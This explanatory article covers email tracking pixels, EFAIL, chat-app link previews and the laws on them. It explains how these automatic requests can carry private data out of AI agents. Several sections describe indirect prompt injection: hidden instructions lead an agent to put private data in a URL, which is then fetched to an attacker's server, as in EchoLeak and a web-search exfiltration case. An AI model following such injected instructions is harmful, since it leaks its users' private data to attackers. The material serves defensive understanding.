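# How image loading, link previews and other convenience features can leak data from AI agents

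## What does a computer send when it loads an image or previews a link?

Email programs, chat apps and web browsers load a lot of material that nobody asked for. A marketing email may contain a picture stored on the sender's server, which the mail program downloads when the reader opens the message. When somebody pastes a link into a group chat, a title, a few words and a thumbnail appear under it. This is a link preview, and developers call the process unfurling. A browser may also fetch a page before anyone clicks on it, so that the page opens faster (prefetching). These are all automatic requests, which are network requests that software makes without the user clicking or approving anything. Each one sends a web address to a server, and whoever runs that server can read the address.

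For most of the web's history, the usual consequence was a modest loss of privacy, because senders could find out who had opened their emails and when. The harm can be greater with AI agents, which are AI models that can read a user's data and act through software, for instance by writing messages, files or web addresses. If an attacker tricks an agent into writing an address containing private data, a feature that loads images or previews links may send that data straight to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who has no right to it.

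### The parts of a web address

Mozilla's *What is a URL?* compares a web address, or URL, to a postal address. The URL starts with a scheme, usually "https", which specifies the protocol the browser should use. The domain, such as example.com, identifies the server. The path follows after a slash and points to a particular thing on that server. On the early web, the path matched a real file in a folder, but today the server's software can interpret it in almost any way its owner chooses. A query string may follow a question mark and carry extra data to the server, such as the words someone has typed into a search box. Some addresses end with a # sign and a fragment, which specifies where on the page the browser should scroll to. The browser sends the server everything in the address except the fragment.

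The path and the query string matter most for leaks because both can hold almost any text, and a lot of it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the standard that defines how browsers and servers communicate, recommends that all software handle addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which is enough for roughly a thousand words of English.

### One request, step by step

OpenAI gives a harmless example on a help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*. A user asks ChatGPT where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT knows that the user lives in London, so it offers a link to a car-search site, with the domain example.com and the path /car_search/London. The link is useful, and nobody has attacked anyone. But a visit to it also tells the car-search site that this visitor lives in London. (The city sits in the path here. A safeguard that looked only at query strings would miss it.)

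Suppose the user clicks. The browser is then the fetcher, which simply means the program that makes the request, and the following happens:

1. The browser asks a name service for the numerical network address (the IP address) that belongs to example.com.
2. It opens a connection to the machine at that IP address and, since the scheme is https, encrypts the connection.
3. It sends a short message. This opens with the word GET and the path and query string, and continues with a few lines called headers. One header repeats the domain. Another, User-Agent, names the program that is asking. The browser may add the languages that the user prefers, the page on which the link stood, and any cookies that the site set earlier.
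4. The server replies with a status code and, if all goes well, the page. It also adds a line to its log.

Even a minimal request can disclose more than people expect. An example in *HTTP Semantics* asks for a small text file and has only three headers, but one of them lists English and Māori as the preferred languages. *HTTP Semantics* later warns that a set of languages can correlate strongly with membership of an ethnic group.

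The web server records the requested address in its log. According to Apache's *Log Files*, a standard line in an Apache server's log holds the requester's IP address, the time to the second, the path and query string, the status code and the size of the reply. A common longer format adds the User-Agent and the referring page. The car-search site would therefore record "London" on the same line as the visitor's IP address and the time of the visit, without having installed anything special.

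The server receives the requested address before it replies, even if it then returns an error, an empty file or nothing at all. Apache's log also records failed requests, with a status code that marks the failure. The image or page doesn't need to exist, since anyone can make up an address on a server they control and wait for a request to arrive. The user may see a broken image or nothing at all. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that embedded images and link previews can send a request in the background without the user noticing.

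Encryption does not help either. *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* (Miessler, 2015) explains that HTTPS hides the whole address from eavesdroppers along the way. But the receiving server must still read the address to respond, and servers often log what they read. Fielding and colleagues state the general rule that addresses are "intended to be shared, not secured".

### What the log holds when someone else makes the request

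In the car-search example, the user's own browser made the request, but often another machine does. A chat company may fetch the page on its own server to build a preview, and a mail provider may load pictures through an image proxy, a server that fetches remote images so that their host does not see the user's device. This changes only part of what appears in the log.

| Fetcher | IP address in the log | What else the request discloses | Path and query string |
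|---|---|---|---|
| The user's browser | The user's own connection | Browser, languages, possibly cookies and the referring page | Complete |
| A chat company's server | The company's | Usually the name of the company's robot | Complete |
| An image proxy | The proxy's | Little or nothing about the user's device | Complete |

Slack, the workplace chat company, explains on a web page for site owners that the robot that builds its link previews identifies itself as Slackbot-LinkExpanding. The robot reads as little of the linked page as it can to find a title and similar details, and it also fetches any image, video or audio file those details refer to. Site owners who see this name in their access logs can tell that somebody posted the link in Slack, but not from which computer.

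Gmail, for example, loads the images in messages through Google's own proxy servers, as Google's *Set up an image URL proxy allowlist* describes. When the software engineer Filippo Valsorda tested the system, the proxy hid his IP address, but his server still received a request each time he loaded the test image. If a sender gives every recipient a differently named image, one such request is enough to show which recipient opened the email. Google acknowledged in its help text, which a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security (2015), that senders might still learn this. The proxy hides the device and its location from the sender, but it must pass on the image's URL to get the picture, so it can't hide what the URL contains.

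AI companies also run fetchers. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how these fetchers appear to websites. They set up their own sites, asked AI services questions about the pages, and read the server logs. OpenAI's fetcher identified itself as ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's as Claude-User, and both sent their requests from one or two cloud networks. The fetcher of xAI, the maker of Grok, looked like an ordinary browser on a Mac. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 different IP addresses, spread over about 1,260 networks. A site owner could hardly have known from the usual clues that an AI service had sent them.

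The researchers identified each service by a label they had put in the query string of its test URL. The label reached the log intact, regardless of the fetcher's user-agent string or IP address. Private data in a URL would reach the log the same way.

Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of pages and use them to answer other people's questions, so a second question about a page may be answered without a request to the site. This is unlikely to prevent a leak, because an address that contains one person's data is normally new and no one has a stored copy of its page.

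### Who writes, who fetches and who receives

A request involves a writer, a fetcher and a receiver. In the car-search example, ChatGPT writes the address, the user's browser fetches it and the car-search site receives the request. Most privacy engineering, such as image proxies, has focused on the fetcher, but the important change with agents is in who writes the address.

A tracking pixel is a tiny remote image with an address unique to the recipient, which senders use to learn when someone opens a message. The recipient's mail program or a proxy loads the image by requesting that address from the sender's server. The address can contain only what the sender already knows, such as a customer number. From the request, the sender also learns that this customer has opened the message, at what time, and perhaps from where. The request cannot reveal what is in the customer's other emails, because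 the sender wrote the address without having seen them.

There were exceptions before AI, such as web forms that copy whatever the user types into the URL's query string. Fielding and colleagues advise developers to send sensitive entries in the body of the request instead. But a form's designer chooses its fields in advance, and the user fills them in knowingly.

An agent can compose any address, and it does so with access to the user's data, which in one case was a home city and in another a mailbox or a company's internal documents. Even when a preview robot works as intended, it cannot distinguish a path that ends in "London" because that is the title of a public page from one that ends in "London" because of a fact about the person in the chat. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described how this affects chat apps. If a chatbot has access to private data and an attacker can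 manipulate it, the chatbot may post a link to the attacker's server with the data in the address, and unfurling the link leaks the data.

### How an outsider gets the agent to write the address

The usual method is indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in an email, page or file, and an AI model that reads the text follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI notes on its help page about links that a third party may lie to ChatGPT or insert malicious instructions.

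The method works because a language model receives the user's question, the developer's rules and the web page it is supposed to summarise as one long sequence of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and may only have asked for a summary.

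*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes a typical attack on an agent that can search the web and read a company's internal knowledge base. Someone asks the agent to summarise a blog post that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, looks up confidential company data, and sends it to the attacker's server in an ordinary web request, using the same search tool it used to read the post. The attacker needs only a web page and a server that logs requests, with no access to the company's network.

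The interface determines whether the user has to click a link for the data to leak. In a one-click leak, the agent writes a link containing the data, which is sent when the user clicks. In a zero-click leak, the software makes the request by itself. According to the security company PromptArmor, a malicious link that an agent sends through a messaging app would typically need a click, but if link previews are on, the same link can leak the data as soon as the message arrives.

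A "zero-click" attack can still depend on something the victim does. The best-known example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs reported in 2025 and presented as the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison (2025) recounts in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the victim had to ask Copilot an innocent question, which led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email, but never had to click on anything suspicious. A one-click leak at least gives a careful user, or a warning from the software, a chance to stop the request. How much this helps is debatable, since the visible text of a link need not show where it leads.

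### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into finding private data and sending it out, but this kind of theft fails if any one of them is missing.

Image loading, link previews and prefetching belong to the third condition, the way out. Willison counts anything that can make a web request as a way out, including an image load and even a link that the user has to click. In a later post he called this condition generally the easiest of the three to remove, which seems right for most products. An email assistant would be pointless if it could not read the user's mail, and not much better if it could read only mail from trusted senders, but most people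 could live without pictures from unknown servers in its answers. In his essay on the trifecta, Willison lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the way out.

The main alternative is to detect malicious instructions before the model acts on them. Willison distrusts products that promise this. Even if a filter catches 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version gets through.

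Willison acknowledges that it is difficult to block the ways an agent could send data out. Once users combine tools from different suppliers, these become "almost limitless", and no single vendor controls them all. A company that builds a chat assistant can decide whether the assistant's window loads remote images, but it has much less control over what happens when the assistant's text appears in another company's mail program or chat app, where link previews may be on by default.

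## How did remote images in email become tracking devices, and what did mail providers change?

Email began as plain text, so mail programs had nothing to fetch. Later programs could display HTML, the language of web pages, which let senders include images stored on a remote server. According to *I never signed up for this!* (Englehardt, Han and Narayanan, 2018), mail programs strip out JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, but allow remote images and style sheets. A message therefore cannot run a program on the reader's computer, but it can make the computer contact a server. Email tracking grew into a thriving business that relies on these requests.

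### How a tracking pixel works

Suppose a shop sends a newsletter to 10,000 customers and wants to know who reads it. It puts a tracking pixel with a different web address in each copy and, when a request arrives, looks up whose copy contained that address. A large photograph would work just as well, as long as its address was unique. *Robust identification of email tracking* (2018) explains that if every copy contains the same address, the sender gets only totals for the whole mailing.

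Besides the time of opening, the sender gets an IP address, which it can use to guess a city, region or country. It usually also gets the name of the mail program and the type of device. If the program requests the image again at each opening, the sender also sees how often the reader reopened the message. Someone who collects enough of these records learns a fair amount about a person's day. Xu, Hao and colleagues warn in *Privacy Risk Assessment on Email Tracking* that people with bad intentions could use them for covert surveillance.

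### How much email contains trackers?

Englehardt and his co-authors wrote a program that visited 15,700 websites, looked for newsletter sign-up forms and filled them in. This brought in 12,618 emails from 902 senders. They then opened every email twice in a simulated webmail program and recorded the resulting requests.

Of these emails, 85% loaded content from a third party, meaning a domain that belonged neither to the site where the program had signed up nor to the sender's email address. In 70% of the emails, public block lists classed some of the content as trackers. Emails with third-party content typically contacted two third parties, but a few contacted about 50.

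Twenty-nine percent of the emails passed the recipient's email address to a third party, inside the web address of a request. Englehardt and colleagues judged 62% of these leaks to be intentional. They could tell because mail programs don't run JavaScript, so the sender must have put in any web address that appears in the message itself. In one example, an image in an email from the *Washington Examiner* set off a chain of thirteen requests. The first contained the reader's email address in plain text. The newspaper's server then redirected the mail program to LiveIntent, an advertising company, with the email address in scrambled form, and LiveIntent redirected the program to several other companies.

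The advertising industry usually defends itself by saying that it hashes email addresses, which turns them into codes that nobody can directly reverse. Englehardt and colleagues respond that anyone with a list of email addresses can compute the same codes and look for matches.

They point out that their collection does not represent a typical mailbox, since it consists entirely of commercial mailing lists. A 2019 study by Hu, Peng and Wang found less tracking in a different sample. It covered 2.3 million emails from seven disposable email services, which people use to register for websites without giving their real address. According to PortSwigger's *50% of high-ranked domains can see when you open an email*, 24.6% of these emails contained at least one tracking link.

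Proton's *Spam Watch 2025*, which has the most recent figures, found that some large US retailers still tracked their marketing emails heavily. Three clothing brands, Victoria's Secret, VS Pink and Aerie, averaged 9 to 14 trackers per message, the highest in the study, while H&M, New Balance and three other retailers sent none. Proton sells private email, so it has an interest in the subject, and its selection of retailers is weak evidence about email in general.

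### EFAIL

In all these cases, the web address contained only what the sender already knew. But in May 2018, researchers from two German universities and the chip company NXP disclosed an attack that could make a mail program send an attacker the text of an encrypted message (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, *Efail*).

The attack targeted OpenPGP and S/MIME, two standards for end-to-end encryption. Journalists, activists and companies use them to keep messages secret even if someone breaks into the mail server. According to the researchers' website, EFAIL, the attacker first needs a copy of an encrypted message, which may be years old. The attacker alters the message, without being able to read it, and sends it to someone who can decrypt it, such as the original recipient. The victim's mail program decrypts the message and loads its remote content, requesting a web address that now contains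 the decrypted text. The attacker can then read that text in a server log.

The researchers found ways to get text out of 25 of the 35 S/MIME programs and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs they tested. With S/MIME, one altered email could expose the text of up to 500 others. A careful user's messages could still be exposed, because senders normally encrypt a message for themselves as well as for every recipient, and the attack works if any one of these people has a vulnerable program.

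EFAIL is the closest older parallel to leaks from AI agents. In both, the attacker writes a message and owns a server but has no access to the secret. The victim's software does have access, and it puts the secret into a web address. The main difference is that the mail programs mishandled altered messages in particular ways that engineers could trace and correct, whereas an agent may follow hidden instructions in any wording.

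EFAIL proved difficult to fix. As the safest short-term measure, the researchers advised people to decrypt messages in a separate application that could not load anything. They also suggested switching off HTML, which blocks the most obvious way to leak the decrypted text, but not every way. Many vendors released patches, but other people then published ways around the Thunderbird and Apple Mail patches. The researchers argued that only changes to the standards would remove the underlying causes. A later draft of the S/MIME standard recommended encryption that detects tampering and warned developers to treat the parts of a mixed message as if they came from different sources. That separation is hard to apply to a language model, which reads everything as one sequence.

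### Blocking remote images

The simplest defence against tracking is to block remote images until the reader asks for them, as Gmail did until December 2013. The sender learns nothing from blocked images, not even that the message arrived, but gets all the information a tracking pixel normally reveals once the reader displays them.

Blocking remote images is inconvenient because many commercial emails are hard to read without pictures, and a reader who wants to see them must usually load the tracking pixel too. Mail programs have therefore differed in their defaults. When Englehardt and colleagues tested 16 of them in 2017, five blocked all remote images by default, including Thunderbird, Yahoo Mail and Outlook 2016. Eight blocked them only in suspected spam, and three did not block them at all.

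Some tools block only trackers and display everything else, but they have to recognise a tracker first. In the 2018 study, two widely used block lists reduced the number of third parties that received email addresses from 99 to 51. *Hard to See, Harder to Block* (Cernera, Imperati and colleagues, 2025) is about the difficulty of detecting tracking pixels.

Blocking images also doesn't stop links from leaking data. Englehardt and colleagues followed a sample of the links in the emails they studied, and 11% led to pages that passed the reader's email address to a third party.

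### Gmail's image proxy

On 12 December 2013, Google announced that Gmail would display images automatically and load them through its own proxy servers. *Images Now Showing* (Rae-Grant, 2013) presented this mainly as a gain in security and convenience. Gmail had asked before showing images because unknown senders might use them to attack the reader's computer. Now Google would check the images for malware, and nobody would have to press "that pesky 'display images below' link again". Users could choose to keep being asked, and still can (Google, *Turn images on or off in Gmail*).

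Senders lost some information. MarTech's *How Gmail Improved Security & Email Analytics by Caching Images* told marketers that every message opened in Gmail would now appear to have been opened in Firefox in Mountain View, California, where Google's image servers were. The proxy also stops cookies from reaching the sender. Englehardt and colleagues consider this its most important benefit, because advertisers use cookies to connect an email address with a person's web browsing. The protection applies only in Gmail's own website and apps, so someone who reads the same mailbox in another program depends on that program's settings.

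But senders could still see who had opened a message. Google keeps copies of the images it loads, and a shared image would look the same to Google for every recipient. *Gmail Adds Image Caching*, by the email analytics firm Litmus, therefore advised the firm's customers to give each recipient a separate image address. Litmus could then record the first time each recipient opened the message. Valsorda's test showed that the stored copies did not reliably hide later openings either.

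The change was in one respect worse for people who had never pressed the button. Senders had previously received no request from them, but now received one the first time they opened each email. MarTech reported that the share of all recorded openings from Gmail's web version rose from 2% to almost a fifth. Automatic loading probably accounts for much of this increase, though some may reflect changes in how analytics firms classified the requests.

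A proxy still sends the full image address to the sender's server, including any data in it. Englehardt and colleagues point out that this data includes the recipient's email address, and that a proxy can make the leak harder to stop. The mail provider rewrites every image address to point to its own server, so a blocking tool in the reader's browser can no longer see which tracker is behind it. Hiding the reader's device would not have stopped EFAIL either, because the stolen text was in the image address. The same limit applies when AI products load images through a company's own server.

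### Apple's Mail Privacy Protection

Apple also tried to hide whether someone had read an email. It announced Mail Privacy Protection in June 2021 for iOS 15, iPadOS 15 and macOS Monterey. According to MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021), the feature was not on by default, but Apple would offer it to users when they upgraded.

According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*, the Mail app downloads remote content in the background when a message arrives, whether or not the user opens it. A request therefore no longer shows whether, when or how often anyone read the message. The app also sends each request through two relays run by different organisations. One has access to the user's IP address and the other to the content being loaded, but neither has access to both.

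The sender still receives a request for the unique address, and can probably conclude that the message reached a working mailbox. But such requests are almost worthless as evidence that someone read the message. They also cause problems for researchers. *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), a study of phishing, used a tracking image to record who opened its test emails, and noted that Gmail's and Apple Mail's servers can generate opens and clicks that no person made.

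Mail Privacy Protection has gaps. If the app cannot load content privately, for example because the user has a VPN, it asks before loading it, and tapping "Load Content" bypasses the protection, according to Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately'*. Grepular's undated blog post *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work* disputes that the background download works as described. It reports that two iPhones loaded images only when the user opened the message, even after hours of waiting, so the sender could still tell that it had been opened. This was one person's test with one mail account, and Apple may have changed the software since.

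Ordinary tracking reveals only whether and when someone opened a message, and Apple's method hides this by loading every image in the background. The method doesn't help if an image's address contains stolen data, because loading the image still delivers that data.

### Superhuman's read receipts

Mail programs may also help their users track other people. Superhuman, an email program for professionals, placed a tracking pixel in its customers' outgoing messages by default and called the feature "read receipts". Mike Davidson criticised this on his blog, Mike Industries, in *Superhuman is Spying on You* (June 2019). The sender saw a list of every time a recipient opened the message, with a location for each. Traditional read receipts let the recipient decline, but recipients of Superhuman emails did not know the feature existed.

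Superhuman's chief executive, Rahul Vohra, apologised within days. In *Read Statuses in Superhuman Mail*, the company promised to stop recording locations, remove them from the app, delete the old location data, turn read receipts off by default and let its own users block remote images. It has since made all five changes. Vohra defended read receipts themselves, saying that customers demanded them and competitors offered them. Only 32 of more than 26,000 customer requests had asked for a way to block remote images.

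In *Superhuman’s Superficial Privacy Fixes Do Not Prevent It From Spying on You* (Mike Industries, 2019), Davidson objected that any customer who switched the feature on could still see exactly when and how often someone had opened a message, and that Superhuman still did not tell the recipient. He also asked why the company would use a technology on others when it now protected its own customers from it.

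His description largely still holds. Superhuman's *From Guessing to Knowing*, a current help page, says that senders who turn on read statuses can see each person who opened a message, when they opened it and on what device. A newer team feature also lets colleagues see how many times a recipient has read an email that one of them sent, and whether on a laptop or a phone. The new default probably reduced accidental tracking, but recipients still have to protect themselves.

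### What the law requires

In the European Union, a sender usually needs the recipient's consent for a tracking pixel. The rule comes from Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the provision behind cookie banners, which restricts access to information on a person's device. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, confirmed in guidelines adopted in October 2024 that Article 5(3) covers pixels in email. The Board reasoned that a sender who includes a pixel instructs the recipient's device to send back an identifier, and so gains access to information on the device.

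The most detailed guidance is *On tracking pixels in emails* (2026), a recommendation by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL adopted it on 12 March 2026 and published it on 14 April, according to Inside Privacy's *CNIL Publishes Recommendation on Email Tracking Pixels*. Under the recommendation, a sender needs consent to measure individual openings if the purpose is to improve a campaign, build profiles for advertising elsewhere, or look for suspected fraud. The sender needs this consent even for messages that can be sent without consent, such as order confirmations.

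The two main exemptions cover only emails that the recipient asked for or that belong to a service the recipient requested. A sender may use a pixel to help secure a login, for instance by checking that someone opened the email containing the security code on a device known to be theirs. A sender may also use one to find inactive recipients and email them less often or not at all. In that case, the sender should in principle keep only the date of the latest opening, without the time, and overwrite it at each new opening.

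A sender may ask for consent by emailing a link, but some mail programs load links before anyone clicks on them, which could register consent that nobody gave. CNIL therefore recommends that the link lead to a page where the person must press a button to consent.

The recommendation has applied since its publication, but it is, in its own words, "neither regulatory nor exhaustive". The binding rule is Article 82 of the French Data Protection Act, which implements the directive. Senders could keep using pixels for email addresses they already held if they informed the recipients and let them object, in principle within three months. That period ended in mid-July 2026. The law firm BCLP considers that CNIL goes further than its European counterparts (*Tracking pixels in emails*, 2026). The Lithuanian authority, VDAI (2026), issued its own recommendation in March, which lists what pixels can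 collect and explains how to block them.

In the United States, people who object to email tracking have mostly had to rely on older wiretapping laws. Claims under federal law are difficult, according to the law firm Pillsbury, because the plaintiff must show that someone intercepted a communication in transit or broke into stored messages, while a pixel typically just triggers an image request that reveals the email was opened. Plaintiffs have also sued under California's Invasion of Privacy Act.

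## What do link previews in messaging apps disclose, and how did the apps limit it?

In email, the recipient's mail program or a proxy requests a remote image. Chat apps vary more in how they fetch the page for a link preview. The request may come from the sender's phone, each recipient's phone, or the chat company's server, and each arrangement exposes different people.

### From pasting a link to seeing the preview

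WhatsApp's *Link Previews*, a guide for website owners updated in May 2026, describes how the app builds a preview. Once a link appears in the message box, WhatsApp requests the page and searches the first 300 KB for a title, a description and the address of a picture, which the site's owner supplies using a common labelling convention called Open Graph. WhatsApp then fetches the picture, which should be smaller than 600 KB, and shows the preview above the message box.

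All this happens before the user taps "send", so the app may contact the site even if the user pastes a link and then deletes the message. In the desktop code from Signal (2022), the app starts the fetch a fifth of a second after the user stops typing. Signal's users can remove a preview by tapping an X, but the app has normally fetched the page by then.

The request also includes some information about the app. WhatsApp's includes the app's version, whether it runs on Android, iOS or the web, and a preferred language, which the guide describes as the recipient's. For a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *You've Been Previewed*, Stefan Popa (2021) set up a small website, sent links to it between phones in 16 messaging apps, and read the server's log. In most cases the log showed which app someone had used. Several apps, including Signal and Viber, made a new request each time a user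 sent the link, so the site's owner could roughly estimate how many people had received it.

### Who fetches the page?

The table compares the four designs. The examples come from tests in 2020.

| Who fetches the page | IP address the site receives | Can the chat company read the link? | Who gets the page's content | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's device | The sender's | Not if the chat is end-to-end encrypted | The sender's device, which passes on a preview | iMessage, Viber, WhatsApp |
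| The recipient's device | Each recipient's | Not if the chat is end-to-end encrypted | Each recipient's device | Reddit's chat, before a fix |
| The company's server | The company's | Yes | The company, which passes on a preview | Discord, Slack, Telegram |
| Nobody (no preview) | None until someone opens the link | Not if the chat is end-to-end encrypted | Nobody until someone opens the link | Threema, TikTok, WeChat |

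If the recipient's device fetches the page, a link works much like a tracking pixel. An attacker can send a link to a server they control, and the recipient's phone contacts that server as soon as the message appears on the screen. The attacker learns the recipient's IP address and therefore their rough location. In a group chat, this can happen to every member.

Popa found this problem in the messaging app imo, which had more than 500 million downloads on Google's Play Store. The app fetched the linked page from the sender's phone, then again from each recipient's phone when the recipient opened the message. The requests also disclosed each phone's model and Android version.

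A preview made on the sender's device avoids this, because the sender's app attaches the preview to the message and the recipient's app displays it without contacting the site. The site still learns the sender's IP address, which can matter to someone who shares a link because they distrust it. Bellingcat's *How To Blow Your Online Cover With URL Previews* (2019) warned online investigators about this exposure. In its test, a link posted in Slack produced a request from the author's office connection. In the later tests, the request came from Slack's servers, so Slack may have changed its design or the first result may have been a mistake.

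A VPN did not always hide the sender's IP address either. In Popa's test, WhatsApp's desktop version sent its messages through the user's phone, so the site received the phone's IP address even if the computer was using a VPN.

When a messaging company's server fetches the preview, it hides the sender's and recipient's IP addresses from the linked site, but the company learns the link and receives at least part of the page. This conflicts with end-to-end encryption, which is supposed to keep the company from reading messages. Popa found that LINE, Google Messages and Telegram used servers for previews even in encrypted chats. Facebook Messenger, Skype and KakaoTalk left previews out of their encrypted chats, which kept the links private.

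### What Haj Bakry and Mysk found in 2020

The best-known study of the subject is Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), which Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk published that October after doing the research in their spare time. They tested the iOS and Android versions of popular chat apps, partly by sending links to files on their own server and watching what came to fetch them. SecurityWeek's *Link Previews in Chat Apps Pose Privacy, Security Issues* lists 17 apps:

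- Threema, TikTok and WeChat made no previews, and neither did Signal if the user had switched them off.
- In iMessage, Viber, WhatsApp and Signal with previews on, the sender's device made them.
- In Reddit's chat and one app that the researchers did not name, the recipient's device made them.
- Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter and Zoom used servers.

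Haj Bakry and Mysk considered the design in which the recipient's app generates the preview to be the worst. Reddit fixed it before they published. They withheld the name of the other app that used this design because its developer was still working on a fix.

Their main concern about the server design was private files. If someone sends a colleague a link to a contract on Dropbox or a medical record on OneDrive, the preview server may download the file, and neither person can tell how much of it the server downloaded or how long the company will keep it. A copy may remain on the server even after the sender deletes the original. A break-in at the chat company could then expose documents that nobody knowingly gave it.

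Most of the companies limited the size of these downloads, but not by much:

| App | Most that its servers would download for a preview |
|---|---|
| Discord | 15 MB |
| Google Hangouts, LINE | 20 MB |
| Twitter | 25 MB |
| Zoom | 30 MB |
| LinkedIn, Slack | 50 MB |
| Facebook Messenger | No limit for pictures and videos |
| Instagram | No limit for any file |

Even the lowest of these limits is large enough for most documents and pictures, so the limits do more to keep the company's servers from overloading than to protect privacy. WhatsApp's current guide says the title and description should be in the first 300 KB, which suggests that a preview needs far less data than the limits allow.

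Facebook's servers set no limit on how much they downloaded to make a preview. When the researchers sent a link to a 2.6 GB file through Instagram, several servers began downloading it at once and together fetched about 24.7 GB, more than nine times the file's size. Viber had a similar bug on the sender's phone, which would try to download all of a huge file. This could drain the battery and use up the data allowance.

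Instagram's and LinkedIn's servers also ran JavaScript from the linked page for at least 20 seconds. On LinkedIn, this let the researchers bypass the 50 MB limit. They recommended that preview software never run code from a linked page, because the chat company has no reason to trust that code.

### How the companies responded

Facebook told the researchers that Messenger and Instagram were working as intended. A spokesperson repeated this to SecurityWeek and added that "we don't store that data". If so, the worry about lasting copies does not apply to Facebook, but outsiders could not check this. In February 2021, Haj Bakry and Mysk reported that Facebook had disabled previews in Messenger and Instagram chats for users in Europe, a change they attributed to European regulations.

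Twitter also considered its previews to be working as intended, but did not disclose how long it kept the data. Slack replied that it cached previews for only about 30 minutes, which matched its documentation. Zoom promised to look into the matter. When the study came out, Discord, Google and LinkedIn had not replied, and Viber had not fixed its download bug.

LINE made the clearest change. Its server had been passing the IP addresses of both the sender and the recipient to the linked site, which defeated the main advantage of using a server. LINE agreed that this was wrong and stopped it in new versions. When Popa tested a later version that December, his site received neither address. But LINE continued to send links from encrypted chats to its server, which it considered acceptable. It updated its help pages to disclose this and explain how to turn previews off. Haj Bakry and Mysk thought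 the practice defeated the purpose of end-to-end encryption, because LINE could learn who was sharing which links with whom. Their objection seems right to the extent that people use encryption to keep LINE itself from seeing what they share.

### Signal's proxy

Signal had already tried to hide the sender's IP address without seeing the link itself, building on a method it used for GIF searches. Some messaging services forward their users' searches to a GIF company in readable form. Signal argued that this was worse than using no proxy, because the messaging service then learned both the search term and the chosen GIF. The same objection applies to link previews that a company's server generates.

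The design, as jlund (2019), in *I link therefore I am*, described it on Signal's blog, had three steps:

1. The sender's app connects to the linked site through Signal's proxy, so the site receives the proxy's IP address.
2. The app and the site set up an encrypted connection through the proxy. Signal can pass the data along but cannot read the full URL or the page.
3. The app requests the preview picture in overlapping blocks of a fixed size, which hides the picture's true size from the proxy.

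The cost was that very few links had previews. At launch, the feature supported only Imgur, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube.

Signal has since dropped that restriction. According to Signal's *Can link previews be disabled?*, previews are available for every site whose address starts with https. It is unclear how far the proxy still applies. The Star's *The price users pay for WhatsApp's handy new link previews* (2026) reports that linked sites do not receive Signal users' IP addresses, while Mozilla Foundation's *Signal Privacy Review* describes a proxy for "popular websites". But when Popa sent a link to his own site with Signal's Android app in November 2020, his log recorded his real IP address. A change to Signal's desktop code, *Use createHTTPSAgent for all requests*, also suggests that preview requests go straight to the site unless the user has set up a proxy.

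These accounts are consistent if Signal uses its proxy only for a few large sites, which would not include Popa's small university site or a server set up by an attacker. Someone who needs to hide their location from the owner of an unfamiliar site would therefore be safer turning previews off than relying on the proxy.

Signal labels its link preview requests as coming from WhatsApp, which hides the app that made them. Popa noticed this in 2020, and a forum user reported it again in *Signal-Android leaks Signal's version and Android's SDK version through user-agent* (throwaway_2024, 2024). The added privacy is a side effect. According to the forum post, a Signal developer had explained that Signal does this because websites return more consistent previews to WhatsApp.

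### Turning previews off

Turning previews off prevents the request, but users have to know that the setting exists. The public version of WhatsApp still had no such setting in March 2024, when Android Central's *WhatsApp will soon let you hide link previews in messages* reported that WhatsApp was testing one. The setting, now called "Disable link previews", is under Settings, Privacy, Advanced. It is off by default, as Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review* points out, so most WhatsApp users probably still disclose their IP address to the sites they link to.

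The switch covers only the links a user sends. That is enough in WhatsApp because the recipient's device does not fetch the page. Wire, another encrypted messenger, works the same way. According to Wire's *Understand link previews*, the recipient's app doesn't have to connect to the site, and senders can switch previews off. Signal's switch is under Settings > Chats, and turning it off on a phone also turns it off on linked computers.

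Workplace apps may leave part of the decision to an administrator. Webex makes previews by default and warns that the site may receive the computer's IP address, but an organisation with the Pro Pack add-on can turn them off for everybody or for particular groups. Status, a small messaging app, instead asks users by default whether they want previews and warns that previews can expose their IP address. The prompt briefly interrupts users, but it lets even those who have never heard of the problem decide.

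### A link that somebody chose to share

Haj Bakry and Mysk note that making a preview on the sender's device assumes that the sender trusts the link. The other designs also assume that a person chose the address and wanted someone else to open it, so turning previews off is the only safeguard that keeps the address itself from the site.

This does little harm when people send the links. Even a private Dropbox link, which may contain a secret code that opens a file, reveals nothing new to Dropbox, which created the code. The risk with such a link is that the chat company gets a copy of the file. But when an AI agent writes a link, perhaps nobody in the chat chose the address or meant to share the information in it.

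## Why do browsers fetch addresses before anyone clicks, and what restrains them?

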